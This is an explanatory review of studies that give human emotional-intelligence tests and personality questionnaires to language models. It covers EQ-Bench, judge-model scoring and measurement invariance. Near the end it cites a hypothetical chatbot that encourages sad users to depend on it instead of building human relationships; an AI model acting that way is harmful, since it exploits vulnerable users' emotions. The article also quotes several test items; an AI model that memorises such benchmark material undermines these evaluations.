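Once a test's items have leaked into training data, a researcher might want a model to write replacements. Schlegel and colleagues conclude that a model can write a first draft, but that pilot and validation studies are still necessary to weed out bad items. Those studies need new participants, and a large part of the reason for using an established test was to avoid recruiting them.

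Among the original tests, only the regulation subtest reached an alpha of 0.7 in these samples. The other four ranged from 0.41 to 0.57. The STEM and the STEU were shortened, which usually lowers alpha, but GEMOK-Blends and the management subtest were complete. So even a test with a long history of use with people can measure an individual rather imprecisely.

### GPT-4 on the Russian MSCEIT

Schlegel and colleagues covered two branches of emotional intelligence, understanding and managing emotions. Vzorin and colleagues had already tested a third. They gave GPT-4 the Russian version of the original MSCEIT, partly because they thought its training data was less likely to contain the answers in Russian. They put each question in a new chat, repeated the procedure three times, and converted the results to standard scores with the Russian norms. They left out the two sections with photographs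 because GPT-4 could not yet handle images well, so there is no score for perceiving emotions and no total score.

GPT-4 scored 124, 128 and 117 for understanding emotions, 108, 103 and 110 for managing them, and 85, 86 and 88 for using them. The understanding scores agree fairly well with the 117 that Wang and colleagues found on SECEU, even though the two norm groups came from different countries. The managing scores were only slightly above the human average. GPT-4's best and worst branches were about 30 to 40 points apart. Testing several branches has the advantage of revealing such gaps, which a single label such as "above-average emotional intelligence" would hide.

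The low score for using emotions came mostly from the section on which feelings help with a particular activity, where GPT-4 scored between 73 and 81. It scored between 90 and 104 in the other section, on relating physical sensations to emotions. GPT-4's answers in these two sections were also the least stable, with 40% changing between runs, compared with 22% for the whole test, and the using branch is a weak part of the test in people too. Both facts give reason to doubt that the low score reflects a machine's lack of moods to draw on. The high scores also need some caution, because Fiori and colleagues found that the original MSCEIT distinguishes best between people of low ability.

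After the third run, Vzorin and colleagues asked GPT-4 to explain its 25 answers in the understanding sections, and two psychologists sorted the explanations by how logical they were. In one item, Maria feels ashamed and begins to feel worthless, and the test-taker chooses what she feels next. GPT-4 chose "ashamed", explaining that this word best describes someone who feels ashamed. The psychologists classed this explanation as meaningless. Of the 19 correct answers, five had meaningless explanations, and another six had explanations that stated a connection without giving a cause.

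Vzorin and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 lacks a deep analysis of emotional experience. Twenty-five explanations from one run are too few to support that conclusion, and GPT-4 gave them only after it had answered, so they may not reflect how it chose. They do show that the version tested could often pick the right option without being able to say why it was right, which a multiple-choice score does not reveal.

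### ChatGPT on the LEAS

The earliest of these results comes from the LEAS, an open-ended test. In January 2023, Elyoseph and colleagues gave its 20 scenes to the free version of ChatGPT. In one, someone driving over a suspension bridge sees a person standing on the wrong side of the guardrail. Each answer can earn up to five points.

ChatGPT scored 85 out of 100. The women in the French sample had averaged 58.94, with a standard deviation of 9.16, so ChatGPT was 2.84 standard deviations above them. A month later, after an update, it scored 98, or 4.26 standard deviations above. (Compared with the men's slightly lower average, the two scores were 2.96 and 4.30 standard deviations above.) On a scale with a human mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, the two scores would be about 143 and 164.

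Elyoseph and colleagues wrote five new scenes in case ChatGPT had seen the originals, and it scored 24 out of 25 on them. They also had two psychologists rate how well the emotions it described fitted the scenes, because complex answers score higher on the LEAS whether or not they are apt. The average rating was 9.76 out of 10. These results support the view that ChatGPT was describing plausible emotions in scenes it had not memorised.

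The comparison with people is weaker. The LEAS normally asks test-takers to imagine themselves in each scene and describe both their own feelings and the other person's. Elyoseph and colleagues replaced "you" with "the human" because they held that ChatGPT has no feelings to report. The French participants therefore had to work out what they would feel, while ChatGPT described two strangers. The change was sensible, but it means the published norm comes from a somewhat different test.

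The 13-point improvement may also partly reflect a change of style toward longer answers, since the score depends on how many distinct feelings an answer describes and how they combine. In a scene where a boss praises an employee's work, the January answer described the boss as impressed and satisfied. The February answer was nearly three times as long and added that the boss was grateful and proud. People writing by hand tend to stop after a sentence or two, whereas a chatbot that has become wordier can easily list more emotions.

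### Other results on the STEU

Williams and Rosman (2025), in *Heartificial Intelligence*, gave the STEU to eleven models of very different sizes. The smallest models, Falcon-7B (15%), Phi-2 (21%) and TinyLlama (24%), did no better than guessing. Mid-sized models scored between 48% and 59%. Gemini 1.5 Pro reached 71%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 73% and GPT-4o 80%. The test therefore separates weak models from strong ones very well, at least over this range.

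Williams and Rosman compared the models with 118 psychology students at the University of Sydney, who had averaged 71%, well above the 60% in the test's original sample. Only GPT-4o clearly outscored these students. Williams and Rosman still write that large language models "consistently outperformed humans" on tests of understanding others. They base this partly on the Strange Stories test, in which the test-taker explains things like white lies and double bluffs. Three models got perfect scores on it, but the highest-scoring human group in the comparison was British eight-year-olds. Researchers who reuse published norms can compare machines only with the groups already tested, who may not be the people a reader has in mind.

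Williams and Rosman also tried a test of facial expressions, which covers part of the perceiving branch that Vzorin and colleagues had to leave out. It shows people's eyes and asks which of six emotions they express. GPT-4o averaged about 83%, compared with 67% for master's students in Milan, though the difference was not statistically significant. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got only 40% despite scoring close to GPT-4o on the STEU, so a good score on written scenes did not predict how well models at that time read faces. Gemini 1.5 Pro recognised anger in 81% of cases but happiness in only 6%.

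*Why We Need a New Framework for Emotional Intelligence in AI* describes another study, in which Dalal, Negi and Picca (2025) took some of a model's "wrong" answers on the STEU and had people rate how plausible they were. Some turned out to be reasonable readings of the situation. This is easy to believe, because when Alfonso's unpleasant supervisor leaves, the answer key accepts only relief, though joy would also be a reasonable reaction.

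A model's score on the STEU may therefore understate how well it understands emotions. People's scores may understate their understanding too, since some of the 40% of answers that the original participants got wrong were presumably also reasonable. Unless someone has those answers rated as well, the finding cannot change the comparison between people and models.

A limited search found no 2026 study that gave any of these established tests to language models. A 2026 paper by Lv and colleagues cites the MSCEIT's validation study, but its hidden-emotion items are new. The scores above therefore come from models that are well out of date. Current models are much more capable and would probably do better, although some of the tests leave little room for higher scores. DeepSeek V3 had already scored 90% on GEMOK-Blends in each of its ten runs.

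### Why a self-report questionnaire is a different matter

Dalal, Negi and Picca also gave models the short form of the TEIQue and compared the results with a published human norm. Unlike the STEM, where an answer is right or wrong regardless of who gives it, the TEIQue has no answer key. *Assessing Workplace Relational Civility (WRC) with a New Multidimensional “Mirror” Measure* quotes one of its statements, "On the whole, I'm pleased with my life", which is true of some people and false of others. The norm shows how strongly people usually agree with the statement, but a respondent's score is informative only if the answer is accurate.

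It is hard to say what would make a language model's answer accurate for some of the statements, such as one about finding it difficult to tell others that you love them. "I can deal effectively with people" could well be true or false of a chatbot, but finding out requires observing how it deals with people.

People can fake their answers to questionnaires like the TEIQue. *Validity evidence for the Hamburg multiple mini-interview* therefore gave the TEIQue to course applicants three months after selection, so that they would not connect the two. Waiting would not solve the problem with a chatbot, because its developer's training affects how it talks about itself in every conversation.

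*RLHF shapes how LLMs see themselves* shows how much models' answers can vary. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains models to favour answers people rate highly.) The models rated themselves from 1 to 5 on 40 statements about styles of thinking. OpenAI's o3 chose 3 for every statement. Claude Opus 4.5 rated itself higher on rational thinking than about 91% of people do, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored below the human average on every scale. The post attributes o3's answers to training that discourages claims about itself, which is plausible, though the answers alone cannot confirm it. A mid-scale score would make o3 look like a person with moderate habits, when it may only have declined to describe itself.

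Williams and Rosman ran into the same difficulty with the Toronto Empathy Questionnaire, another self-report test. Female psychology undergraduates had averaged 44.6 points on it, while GPT-4o scored 14 and five of the eleven models scored 0. Those five may have denied having any empathy, refused to answer, or given unusable answers. Williams and Rosman conclude that language models are low in affective empathy, the capacity to share another person's feelings. But a model that says it has no feelings will score low however well it treats a distressed user, and a developer could raise its score to the students' level by training it to say that it cares.

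## The view that machines are best compared with one another

A company choosing between two models for a support line needs to know which one handles emotions better, not whether either beats the average person. Some developers therefore leave out the human mean and judge a machine test by how well it separates models and how closely its results agree with other measures of the same models.

Standard scores support part of this argument. Suppose that two models score 60 and 50 on a test where the norm group averages 40, with a standard deviation of 10. Their standard scores are 130 and 115. If the group had averaged 70 instead, their standard scores would be 85 and 70, and the first model would still be one standard deviation ahead. The conversion can't change the order of the models or how strongly their scores correlate with another test, so a norm doesn't improve a test used only to rank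 models.

A test without human norms is also cheaper to revise, because new questions don't require a new norm group. Paech has overhauled EQ-Bench twice since 2023 without having to recruit anyone.

### How to judge a test that no person has taken

A ranking is of little use if the gaps between models are smaller than the uncertainty in their scores. *Constructing Domain-Specific Evaluation Sets for LLM-as-a-judge* (2024) measures this with separability, the share of model pairs that a test can distinguish with confidence. Ten models form 45 pairs, so a test that separates 36 of them with confidence has a separability of 80%.

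A test could give models very different scores and still rank them by something irrelevant, such as the length of their answers, so developers also check whether its ranking agrees with one they trust. They often use Chatbot Arena, a website where users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better reply. Here, people judge the models' answers instead of taking the test themselves.

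A high correlation with the trusted ranking can be misleading. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) reports that MT-Bench, an older test of chatbots, had a rank correlation of 0.90 with Chatbot Arena. MT-Bench scored only 22.6% on a stricter measure, which gives credit only when both confidently rank two models in the same order. A test can correlate highly because it easily separates strong models from weak ones, even if it cannot reliably order the strong ones. Arena-Hard, the paper's own set of 500 prompts, scored 90.8% on the stricter measure, with a separability of 87.4%, at a cost of about $20.

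### Sixty dialogues, four emotions each

Paech (2023) brought this approach to emotional intelligence with EQ-Bench. The first version has 60 questions in English, each with a dialogue written by GPT-4. In one, Cecilia tells Brandon, a critic, that his words hurt people, and he answers that he is just doing his job. The model being tested rates from 0 to 10 how offended, empathetic, confident and dismissive Brandon would feel at the end. It then critiques and revises its ratings. GPT-4 also took the test, and dialogues in its own style may have given it an advantage, although Paech set the answer key.

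To illustrate the scoring, Paech uses a model that rates the four emotions 6, 0, 7 and 7, where the key is 1, 0, 4 and 5. The model's ratings add up to 20 and the key to 10, so the first step is to halve the ratings:

| | First emotion | Second | Third | Fourth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's ratings | 6 | 0 | 7 | 7 | 20 |
| Rescaled to total 10 | 3 | 0 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 10 |
| Key | 1 | 0 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
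| Difference | 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 4 |

The score for the question is 10 minus the total difference, which gives 6. Averaging over all the questions and multiplying by ten gives the final score, about 0 for random answers and 100 for full agreement with the key. A model can also do worse than random. If it rated only the second emotion above zero in this example, the total difference would be 20 and the score −10. A result of 60 therefore doesn't mean a model got 60% of the questions right.

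### Paech's objections to SECEU

Paech took the basic format of EQ-Bench from SECEU, a test that Wang and colleagues normed on 541 students, but had four objections to SECEU.

Paech objected that SECEU's answer key is the average of the students' answers, which tends to be middling. When some people think a character is mostly proud and others think mostly surprised, the mean falls in between, on an answer that perhaps none of them gave. Paech also objected that SECEU often asks about emotions that are too similar, which makes the problem worse. In the model airplane item, three of the four emotions (expectant, excited and joyful) describe a pleasant mood, and the key's scores for all four range only from 1.57 to 3.56.

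An answer key with similar ratings for every emotion favours test-takers who don't commit themselves. By EQ-Bench's formula, giving the same rating to all four emotions would earn 6.7 out of 10 on the airplane item, but only 2 on Paech's example. One item from each test is too little for a fair comparison, but these two show how a safe guess scores lower when the key has clear highs and lows. The drawback of EQ-Bench's key is that it rests on one person's judgement.

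Paech also considered SECEU's scenarios too simple. They mostly state what happened to a character, whereas a reader of dialogue must infer from the characters' words what each wants and how the conversation is going.

The remaining objection was that making the four ratings add up to ten tests arithmetic as well as emotional understanding. Wang and colleagues had to fix the answers of models that got the sum wrong. EQ-Bench lets the model rate freely and rescales the ratings afterwards, but this loses some information. Ratings of 6, 0, 7 and 7 earn the same score as ratings of 3, 0, 3.5 and 3.5, though the first set describes much stronger feelings.

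### The evidence for the first version

Paech found that models' scores on the emotional-intelligence test had a correlation of 0.97 with their scores on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, and 0.94 with their Chatbot Arena ratings. Both correlations are very high, but the first is based on 16 models and the second on 11. Their 95% confidence intervals are about 0.91 to 0.99 and about 0.78 to 0.98, respectively.

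The models ranged from small open ones to GPT-4, so the caution about MT-Bench applies here too. A correlation of 0.94 across such a wide range shows that EQ-Bench can separate weak models from strong ones, but not that it can rank five strong models correctly, which is what a company choosing a model usually needs.

Scores varied by 2.93% on average between runs, or a little under two points for a model that scores 60. This is good repeatability for a short test, but it does not account for the luck of which questions the test contains. If a model's scores on single questions have a standard deviation of 3 points out of 10, the standard error of its average over 60 questions is 3/√60, or 0.39, which is about 4 points on the 100-point scale. The ranking is steadier than the individual scores because all the models answer the same questions and so share some of this luck, but a lead of one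 or two points is still weak evidence that one model is better than another.

### Emotional understanding or general intelligence?

Paech took the correlation with MMLU as a sign that EQ-Bench captures some of the same broad intelligence. If so, 60 questions about feelings could stand in for a far longer exam. The idea is reasonable because a model has to follow an argument, notice what Brandon leaves unsaid and keep track of two points of view to work out how he feels. A model that can do this probably reads other difficult texts well too.

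One objection is that EQ-Bench may measure little besides general capability. A correlation of 0.97 means that MMLU scores account for about 94% of the variation in EQ-Bench scores across these models. The remaining 6% includes random error as well as any emotional skill that is independent of general capability. *AttuneBench* raises the same objection, noting that the strong correlation with reasoning tests leaves it unclear whether EQ-Bench isolates emotional intelligence.

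*Safetywashing* (2024) advises developers not to use AI safety tests that correlate highly with general capability, because a company can use them to pass off gains in capability as progress in safety. One of its examples is a test of social bias with a correlation of 0.77, well below EQ-Bench's 0.97. By the same reasoning, a developer who advertises a higher EQ-Bench score as a gain in empathy may only have built a more capable model.

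Both readings of the number can be right, depending on what the test is for. EQ-Bench's closeness to MMLU is useful for quickly checking how good a new model is overall. It is a drawback for the company with the support line, because if its two candidates have the same MMLU score, it needs a test that picks up the differences MMLU misses.

Agreement with another measure supports a claim about emotional intelligence only if that measure is also about emotional intelligence, a restriction that people who use this criterion don't always state. A copy of MMLU would agree with MMLU even better than EQ-Bench does, but it wouldn't be a test of emotional intelligence. Agreement with Chatbot Arena is also limited evidence, because its users vote on questions of every kind, including programming.

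### From ratings to role-plays

A second version of EQ-Bench, released in early 2024, kept the format but increased the number of questions to 171. It also stopped rescaling the ratings, so the strength of the feelings now affected the score.

EQ-Bench 3, from 2025, is practically a different test. According to LLM Stats, a website that collects test results, it has 45 scenarios, most with three prewritten turns. In the role-plays, the model faces a situation such as a parenting problem, a quarrel between partners or tension at work. It describes what it and the others are thinking and feeling, then replies, and afterwards reviews its performance. Other scenarios ask it to analyse a transcript of a conversation.

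This change moves the test from understanding emotions towards managing them. Lv and colleagues' comparison of nine models in English gives a reason to do so. GPT-5 came second at recognising and reasoning about emotions but eighth in emotional dialogue, while Kimi K2 came sixth at the former and first in dialogue. A test made up only of ratings would not have shown this reversal. The researchers found it without any human scores, which also shows how much can be learned from comparing models alone.

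Open-ended replies have no answer key, so another language model, called the judge, evaluates them. The EQ-Bench documentation describes two methods. In the cheaper one, which costs about $1.50 per model, the judge scores each reply from 0 to 20 on several criteria, and the software converts the result to a scale of 0 to 100. This method distinguishes less well between models, especially the best ones.

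The other method costs $10 to $20. The judge compares two models' transcripts of the same scenario and decides which did better, and by how much, on eight criteria. The criteria, listed on the EQ-Bench leaderboard page, include demonstrated empathy, depth of insight, social dexterity, and whether the model validates or challenges the other person as the scene requires. A statistical procedure turns the comparisons into Elo ratings, like those of chess players. On the usual Elo scale, a lead of 100 points means a model should win about 64% of its comparisons.

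The documentation includes a sample run with two models from the French company Mistral. Mistral Medium 3 is rated 1273 (95% confidence interval 1237 to 1308) and Mistral Large 1127 (1092 to 1163). The intervals don't overlap, so the test separates the two. However, Mistral Medium 3 was also the judge, and a judge may favour replies that resemble its own. The run only demonstrates the software, but it illustrates a risk that the first EQ-Bench did not have.

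### What the judge rewards

Using many judges reduces dependence on any one. In *Language Model Council* (2024), 20 models judged one another's replies on a task meant to test emotional intelligence. Their combined verdicts separated the models better and were more consistent than the verdicts of individual judges. The ranking stayed much the same when the researchers removed comparisons in which a model judged its own reply, so self-preference had little effect on the group's ranking, though it could matter more with a single judge.

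A group of judges can still share a preference. The council's judges explained their choices, and they favoured replies that were practical, clear and well structured. These qualities are useful in advice but aren't specific to emotional support. Lv and colleagues attribute GPT-5's poor performance in dialogue partly to its tendency to offer structured lists of solutions to people who wanted to feel understood. The council might well have rewarded the same tendency. Two tests can therefore both separate models sharply and still rank them differently, because their judges disagree about what makes a good reply.

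Shared judges also make the other criterion, agreement between tests, harder to interpret. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), a study of 56 AI tests, points out that when the same model scores several of them, they may correlate partly because of the judge's habits. The first EQ-Bench and MMLU both have fixed answer keys, so a shared judge cannot explain their correlation of 0.97. A shared judge could explain part of any correlation between EQ-Bench 3 and another test scored by the same model.

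The same study considers whether correlations that come mainly from older, weaker models still hold for current ones. EQ-Bench's correlations are open to this doubt because both the models and the test have changed since 2023. Paech's original correlations come from a version in which models rated emotions in dialogues written by GPT-4, so EQ-Bench 3 needs its own evidence.

### Where EQ-Bench stands now

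LLM Stats ranks xAI's Grok 4.1 Thinking first on EQ-Bench 3, with a rating of 1586. The site lists only one other model, the standard Grok 4.1, at 1585. The margins in the Mistral example were about 35 points either way, so a one-point lead is negligible. Both models date from November 2025, so the listing doesn't show which model leads in December 2026.

The rating of 1586 is also harder to interpret than a score on the first EQ-Bench, because it depends on the pool of models and on the judge instead of a fixed answer key. The documentation gives Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from February 2025, as the default judge. If Paech keeps it, a model nearly two years old will be judging far more capable ones, but replacing it would make old and new ratings incomparable unless the new judge also compares the older models again.

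The documentation and leaderboard page for EQ-Bench 3 mention neither a human comparison group nor a correlation with an established test such as the MSCEIT, so neither of Paech's 2023 proposals appears to have been carried out yet. Role-plays would at least make it easy to rank people's replies alongside the models', as *HEART* did.

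## The view that human tests and norms do not carry over to machines

Researchers who hold the first three views disagree about whom to compare a machine with, but they all treat its score as some measure of emotional intelligence. Others object to this, including Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), who in *Position* compare it to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may display a number, but a reading of zero would not mean that the robot is dead.

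Psychologists build a test by choosing a human population, trying out items on a sample of it, keeping the items that behave as the theory predicts, and estimating how each item relates to the quality they want to measure. The scores then have a known meaning within that population. Nobody would give the SAT, a US college entrance exam, to young children and interpret the results as usual, and Sühr and colleagues argue that a language model's score on a human test needs the same caution.

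They claim that anyone who reads a model's score as a human trait must first show that the test works the same way for models as for people. Otherwise people can wrongly take a good score as proof that the model has the trait, which is especially risky if they then rely on a chatbot for something like psychotherapy. They don't claim that models lack human-like traits, which they consider impossible to prove.

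### What equivalence requires

Psychologists call this condition measurement invariance. It is easiest to explain with the equation for a single item:

item score = intercept + loading × construct + error

The construct is the test-taker's true level of a trait such as emotional understanding. The loading is how much the item score rises when the construct rises by one unit, so an item with a loading near zero is almost useless for measuring the construct. The intercept is the expected item score of a test-taker whose construct level is zero, which by convention is the average. The error is everything else that affects the score, such as a misread word.

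If the loadings are equal in two groups, a given difference in the construct produces the same difference in scores in both. Researchers can then compare how strongly the construct relates to other variables in each group. To compare the groups' averages, they also need equal intercepts, because otherwise the items may be easier for one group for reasons unrelated to the construct.

Suppose that a person's score on a short test is 5 plus their level of emotional understanding, which has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For models the intercept is 6, perhaps because they write longer answers and the scoring rewards length, as may have happened when ChatGPT took the LEAS. Leaving out error, the results are:

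| Test-taker | Intercept | Construct level | Test score | Standard score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average person | 5 | 0 | 5 | 100 |
| Better person | 5 | 1 | 6 | 115 |
| Average model | 6 | 0 | 6 | 115 |
| Better model | 6 | 1 | 7 | 130 |

The average model understands emotions no better than the average person, but it scores 115, the same as a person who understands them considerably better. The two models are in the right order and the right distance apart, however, so the test would still be good for ranking models.

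Researchers check for such problems by fitting the equation to both groups' answers, forcing first the loadings and then the intercepts to be equal across groups, and seeing whether the fit gets clearly worse. This can detect bias that differs between items, but in the example above it would miss a bonus that the models get equally on every item, because the data would look exactly as they would if the models really were better. Telling the two explanations apart would take other evidence, such as rescoring the answers after cutting them to equal length.

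The full definition of invariance is stricter still. Test-takers with the same construct level must have the same distribution of scores whatever group they belong to, so the errors must match as well. Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, sets a weaker requirement that depends on the claim being made. A study that describes a single model doesn't need invariance, but one that compares the average scores of people and models needs equal intercepts, or a similar condition for answers on a scale such as 1 to 5. The claim that GPT-4 understands emotions better than most students, based on its SECEU score of 117, is a comparison of this kind.

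### What happens to personality questionnaires

Sühr and colleagues illustrate the problem with a personality test. They gave GPT-4 the 60 statements of the Big Five Inventory-2 100 times, leaving its earlier answers in view. One statement, which describes the respondent as inventive and good at finding clever ways to do things, should reflect only open-mindedness. Among 470 people, its loading on open-mindedness was 0.60, and its next largest loading was 0.22. In GPT-4's answers, its loading on open-mindedness was 0.25, hardly more than the 0.24 on neuroticism. Open-mindedness therefore explains 36% of the variation in people's answers to the statement and about 6% of the variation in GPT-4's, calculated by squaring the loadings.

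This comparison is less direct than it looks because the human loadings describe differences among 470 people, while GPT-4's describe differences among 100 runs of one model. If one person filled in the questionnaire 100 times, the answers would vary with mood and attention, and nobody would expect five personality traits to emerge from that variation. GPT-4 also gave the same answer in every run to 18 of the 60 statements, which the researchers had to leave out. They acknowledge that treating one model as a population is disputable. The alternative is to sample many models, which requires deciding what a representative sample would be.

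Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024), in *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables*, also treated each model as a population. They gave two personality questionnaires to 365 people in the UK and about 400 times to each of three GPT models, then used factor analysis, which finds groups of items whose answers rise and fall together. On the first questionnaire, the groups in the human data largely matched the six traits it is meant to measure, but the groups for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were mostly arbitrary. In both models, the first group consisted almost entirely of reverse-scored statements, where agreeing counts against the trait. GPT-4 Turbo gave the same answer to some items every time, which made the analysis impossible.

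Average scores alone would have hidden these differences between GPT-3.5 and people. GPT-3.5 scored higher than people on "sadistic cruelty", but its runs with higher cruelty scores also tended to score higher on honesty and humility (a correlation of 0.40). In people, the correlation was negative (−0.33). GPT-3.5's high score therefore probably did not reflect cruelty in the human sense.

### Agreeing with a statement and its opposite

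In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) gave 50 statements to three models and compared the answers with those of just over a million people. Their study is the source of the widely repeated finding that language models call themselves both introverted and extraverted. The reverse-scored statements grouped oddly, which suggests that the models were responding partly to the format.

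The measure of "agree bias" is about 0 for a consistent respondent and 4 for one who strongly agrees with everything. People averaged close to 0. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 scored about 1.5, as would a respondent who averaged 3.75 out of 5 on both the ordinary and the reversed statements. GPT-4 scored 0.6, which was higher than 89% of people's scores, but the result was not statistically significant, so the original evidence is firm only for the two weaker models.

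Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, provide much better evidence, from newer models. They gave a 300-item personality questionnaire to 56 models, including GPT-5.4, and compared their answers with those of 20,993 people. People who agree with neuroticism items such as "I worry about things" tend to disagree with reversed items such as "I keep my cool". The correlation between average agreement with the two kinds of item was −0.82 across people but +0.68 across models, so models that agreed more with one kind also tended to agree more with its opposite.

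A simple formula turns this correlation, r, into the share of the differences between respondents that comes from response bias:

share due to bias = (1 + r) / 2

The share for neuroticism is 9% in people and 84% in models. Across all five traits, it ranges from 9% to 16% in people and from 81% to 90% in models. Some models lean towards agreeing and others towards disagreeing, so subtracting a fixed amount from every model's score would not correct the bias. The bias is smaller in the ten proprietary models, which are the most capable of the 56. On two traits it is no larger than a typical person's, and on other traits it is about double that.

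Response bias can also make a bad measurement look reliable. Meyer and colleagues examined 29 scales and tasks on personality and risk-taking. The models' coefficient alpha was between 0.85 and 0.96 when few or no items were reversed, which researchers would normally take as a sign of a coherent trait. Alpha fell to around zero, and was sometimes negative, when about half the items were reversed.

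The same bias can produce a profile that looks human. A model that answers 4 to everything scores 4 on ordinary items and 2 on reverse-scored items, for an average of 3. That is within the range of average scores for the five traits in one human sample, 2.89 to 3.66. In their position paper, Sühr and colleagues give little weight to findings that a model's average personality scores resemble people's, because a respondent with no personality could produce the same averages.

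### Do these problems affect tests with right answers?

Trait questionnaires such as the TEIQue are open to the same problems, but the STEU and the STEM are much less so because their questions have right answers. A model that always chose the first option on these tests would score about as well as one that guessed. Response bias would therefore tend to lower a model's score, so it cannot explain why models have outscored people. Meyer and colleagues also found bias in behavioural tasks, but these, like trait questionnaires, have no right answers. When choosing between lotteries, for example, a model may favour the option labelled "B" whatever the prizes.

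Research on school and science tests is more relevant. *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025) proposes the useful criterion that a model's answers should fit the characteristics, such as difficulty, that the items have for people. *Leveraging LLM-Respondents for Item Evaluation* (2024) compared item characteristics estimated from models' answers with those estimated from people's. The rank correlation was 0.87 for GPT-3.5 and 0.78 for GPT-4, so the more capable model resembled people less.

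*Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) reviews later results and reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. Models can rank items by difficulty much as humans do, though how closely varies widely between subjects and tests. Their estimates of the difficulty levels can be far off. In one case, the typical error was 1.90 on items whose difficulty ranged from −2 to 2, where rating every item as average would have given an error of at most 2. On 1,031 items from a Brazilian national exam, ten models systematically underestimated the difficulty.

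In some of this research, models imitate students of different abilities rather than do their best, so it doesn't apply directly to a model taking the STEU. But it shows that the items people find harder can also be harder for a model, even when the level of difficulty differs. Schlegel and colleagues found a moderate correlation between item difficulty for people and for models, which is compatible with this partial resemblance.

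A brief search found no study that tested an ability emotional-intelligence test for invariance between people and models. The critics are therefore right that nobody seems to have shown equivalence for these tests, but the results from questionnaires don't show that equivalence fails for them. Settling the question would take answers to every item from a large and varied set of models. Schlegel and colleagues tested six, which is far too few, and those six mostly got the same items right. Hugging Face's public leaderboard lists about 4,500 models, but many are variants of a few originals, so they provide much less independent evidence than their number suggests.

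### Objections specific to emotional intelligence

The invariance requirement applies equally to tests of arithmetic or personality. *Why We Need a New Framework for Emotional Intelligence in AI* adds objections specific to emotion. It argues that a text-only test, besides leaving out faces and voices, measures a different construct, "linguistic affective competence". Emotions also develop over time. Recovering from a tactless remark or calming a conversation that is getting heated takes several turns, so a test with one answer per item can't measure either skill.

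The paper also objects to tests that ignore how people use the skill being measured. It argues that someone who reads emotions well in order to exploit others is less emotionally intelligent than someone who uses the same skill for mutual benefit. It gives the example of a chatbot that encourages sad users to depend on it instead of building relationships with other people, and such a chatbot could get full marks on the STEU.

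Most of these objections apply to people's scores as well. A person taking the STEU also reads a text and answers once, and may be a manipulator. But psychologists can study whether people who score well on a written test also read faces well or handle conflicts better. Researchers have to establish these links again for models rather than assume them, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet did well on the STEU but poorly on the test of facial expressions.

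The objection about manipulation depends on the definition. Salovey and Mayer defined emotional intelligence as an ability, and a skilled manipulator can have plenty of it. Someone who wants to know whether a chatbot is good for its users should measure that too, but its absence from the STEU doesn't make the STEU a bad test of understanding. (Inflection AI, a chatbot developer, funded the paper.)

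### Is invariance too much to ask?

Defenders of human tests can reply that psychologists often fall short of this standard too. The comparative fit index (CFI) is a common measure of how well a theory's grouping of items fits the data, and 0.95 or more is conventionally acceptable. Peereboom and colleagues got only 0.75 for their human sample, and note that the structure of such questionnaires regularly differs between human groups, for instance because of culture. In the 2023 study by Sühr and colleagues, the simplest version of the theory fitted GPT-4's answers about as well as people's, with CFIs of 0.78 and 0.79. Rejecting scores as meaningless because they miss the threshold would therefore also mean rejecting much research on human personality.

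Psychologists often accept a weaker standard called partial invariance, in which most items work alike in both groups and the analysis allows for the few that don't. A test of emotional understanding could keep its human norm on that basis if, say, 35 of its 42 items worked alike for humans and machines.

This reply successfully answers the demand for perfect invariance, but it doesn't justify giving the questionnaires to models, because the models' answers fit the intended traits much worse than people's did. Peereboom and colleagues could still recognise those traits in the human data despite the mediocre fit. When Sühr and colleagues divided each trait into three narrower ones, the fit improved to 0.90 for people and fell to 0.55 for GPT-4. The difference between a correlation of −0.82 in people and +0.68 in models is also too large to dismiss as a technicality.

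How much invariance a researcher needs also depends on the wording of the claim. A researcher needs none to say "GPT-4o answered 80% of the STEU items correctly and the students 71%", which only describes the answers, but does need it to say "GPT-4o understands emotions better than the students". A standard score is arithmetically another way of writing the first statement, but its resemblance to IQ encourages people to read it as the second.

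Comparing machines only with one another doesn't avoid the problem entirely. In their position paper, Sühr and colleagues accept that benchmarks are useful for ranking models, but point out that invariance can fail between models too. MMLU has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry, so a developer could raise a model's overall score by training it on legal texts, without making it more intelligent in general. Similarly, training on workplace disputes might raise a model's GECo score without improving how well it understands grief.

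### Tests made for machines

Sühr and colleagues want researchers to start from how models actually differ. Some human traits, such as anxiety, may be meaningless for models, and some useful traits may have no human counterpart. Researchers who study models also have an advantage over psychologists because they can change a model's training data or the order of the answer options and see how the score changes. For the STEU, they could train a model on many descriptions of emotional situations and check whether its score rises more than its scores on unrelated tests.

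*Why We Need a New Framework for Emotional Intelligence in AI* proposes reporting a model's emotional intelligence as two separate results. The first is whether the model meets a minimum standard for a particular use, such as wellness chat. A model that mishandles signs of risk or blames the user fails this standard, even if its average score is high. The second is a profile of how well the model senses emotions, explains them, responds to them and adapts to different people and cultures. Keeping the two results separate makes sense because a single average could hide a dangerous weakness. The paper leaves the test items and scoring rules for later work.

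Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026), who work for the company Evolutionairy AI, move further from human categories in *Machine Psychometrics*. Their "Machine Mindprint" would profile a model on qualities such as how well its confidence matches its accuracy, how easily users sway it and how stable it is across contexts. It would not compare the model with the average person.

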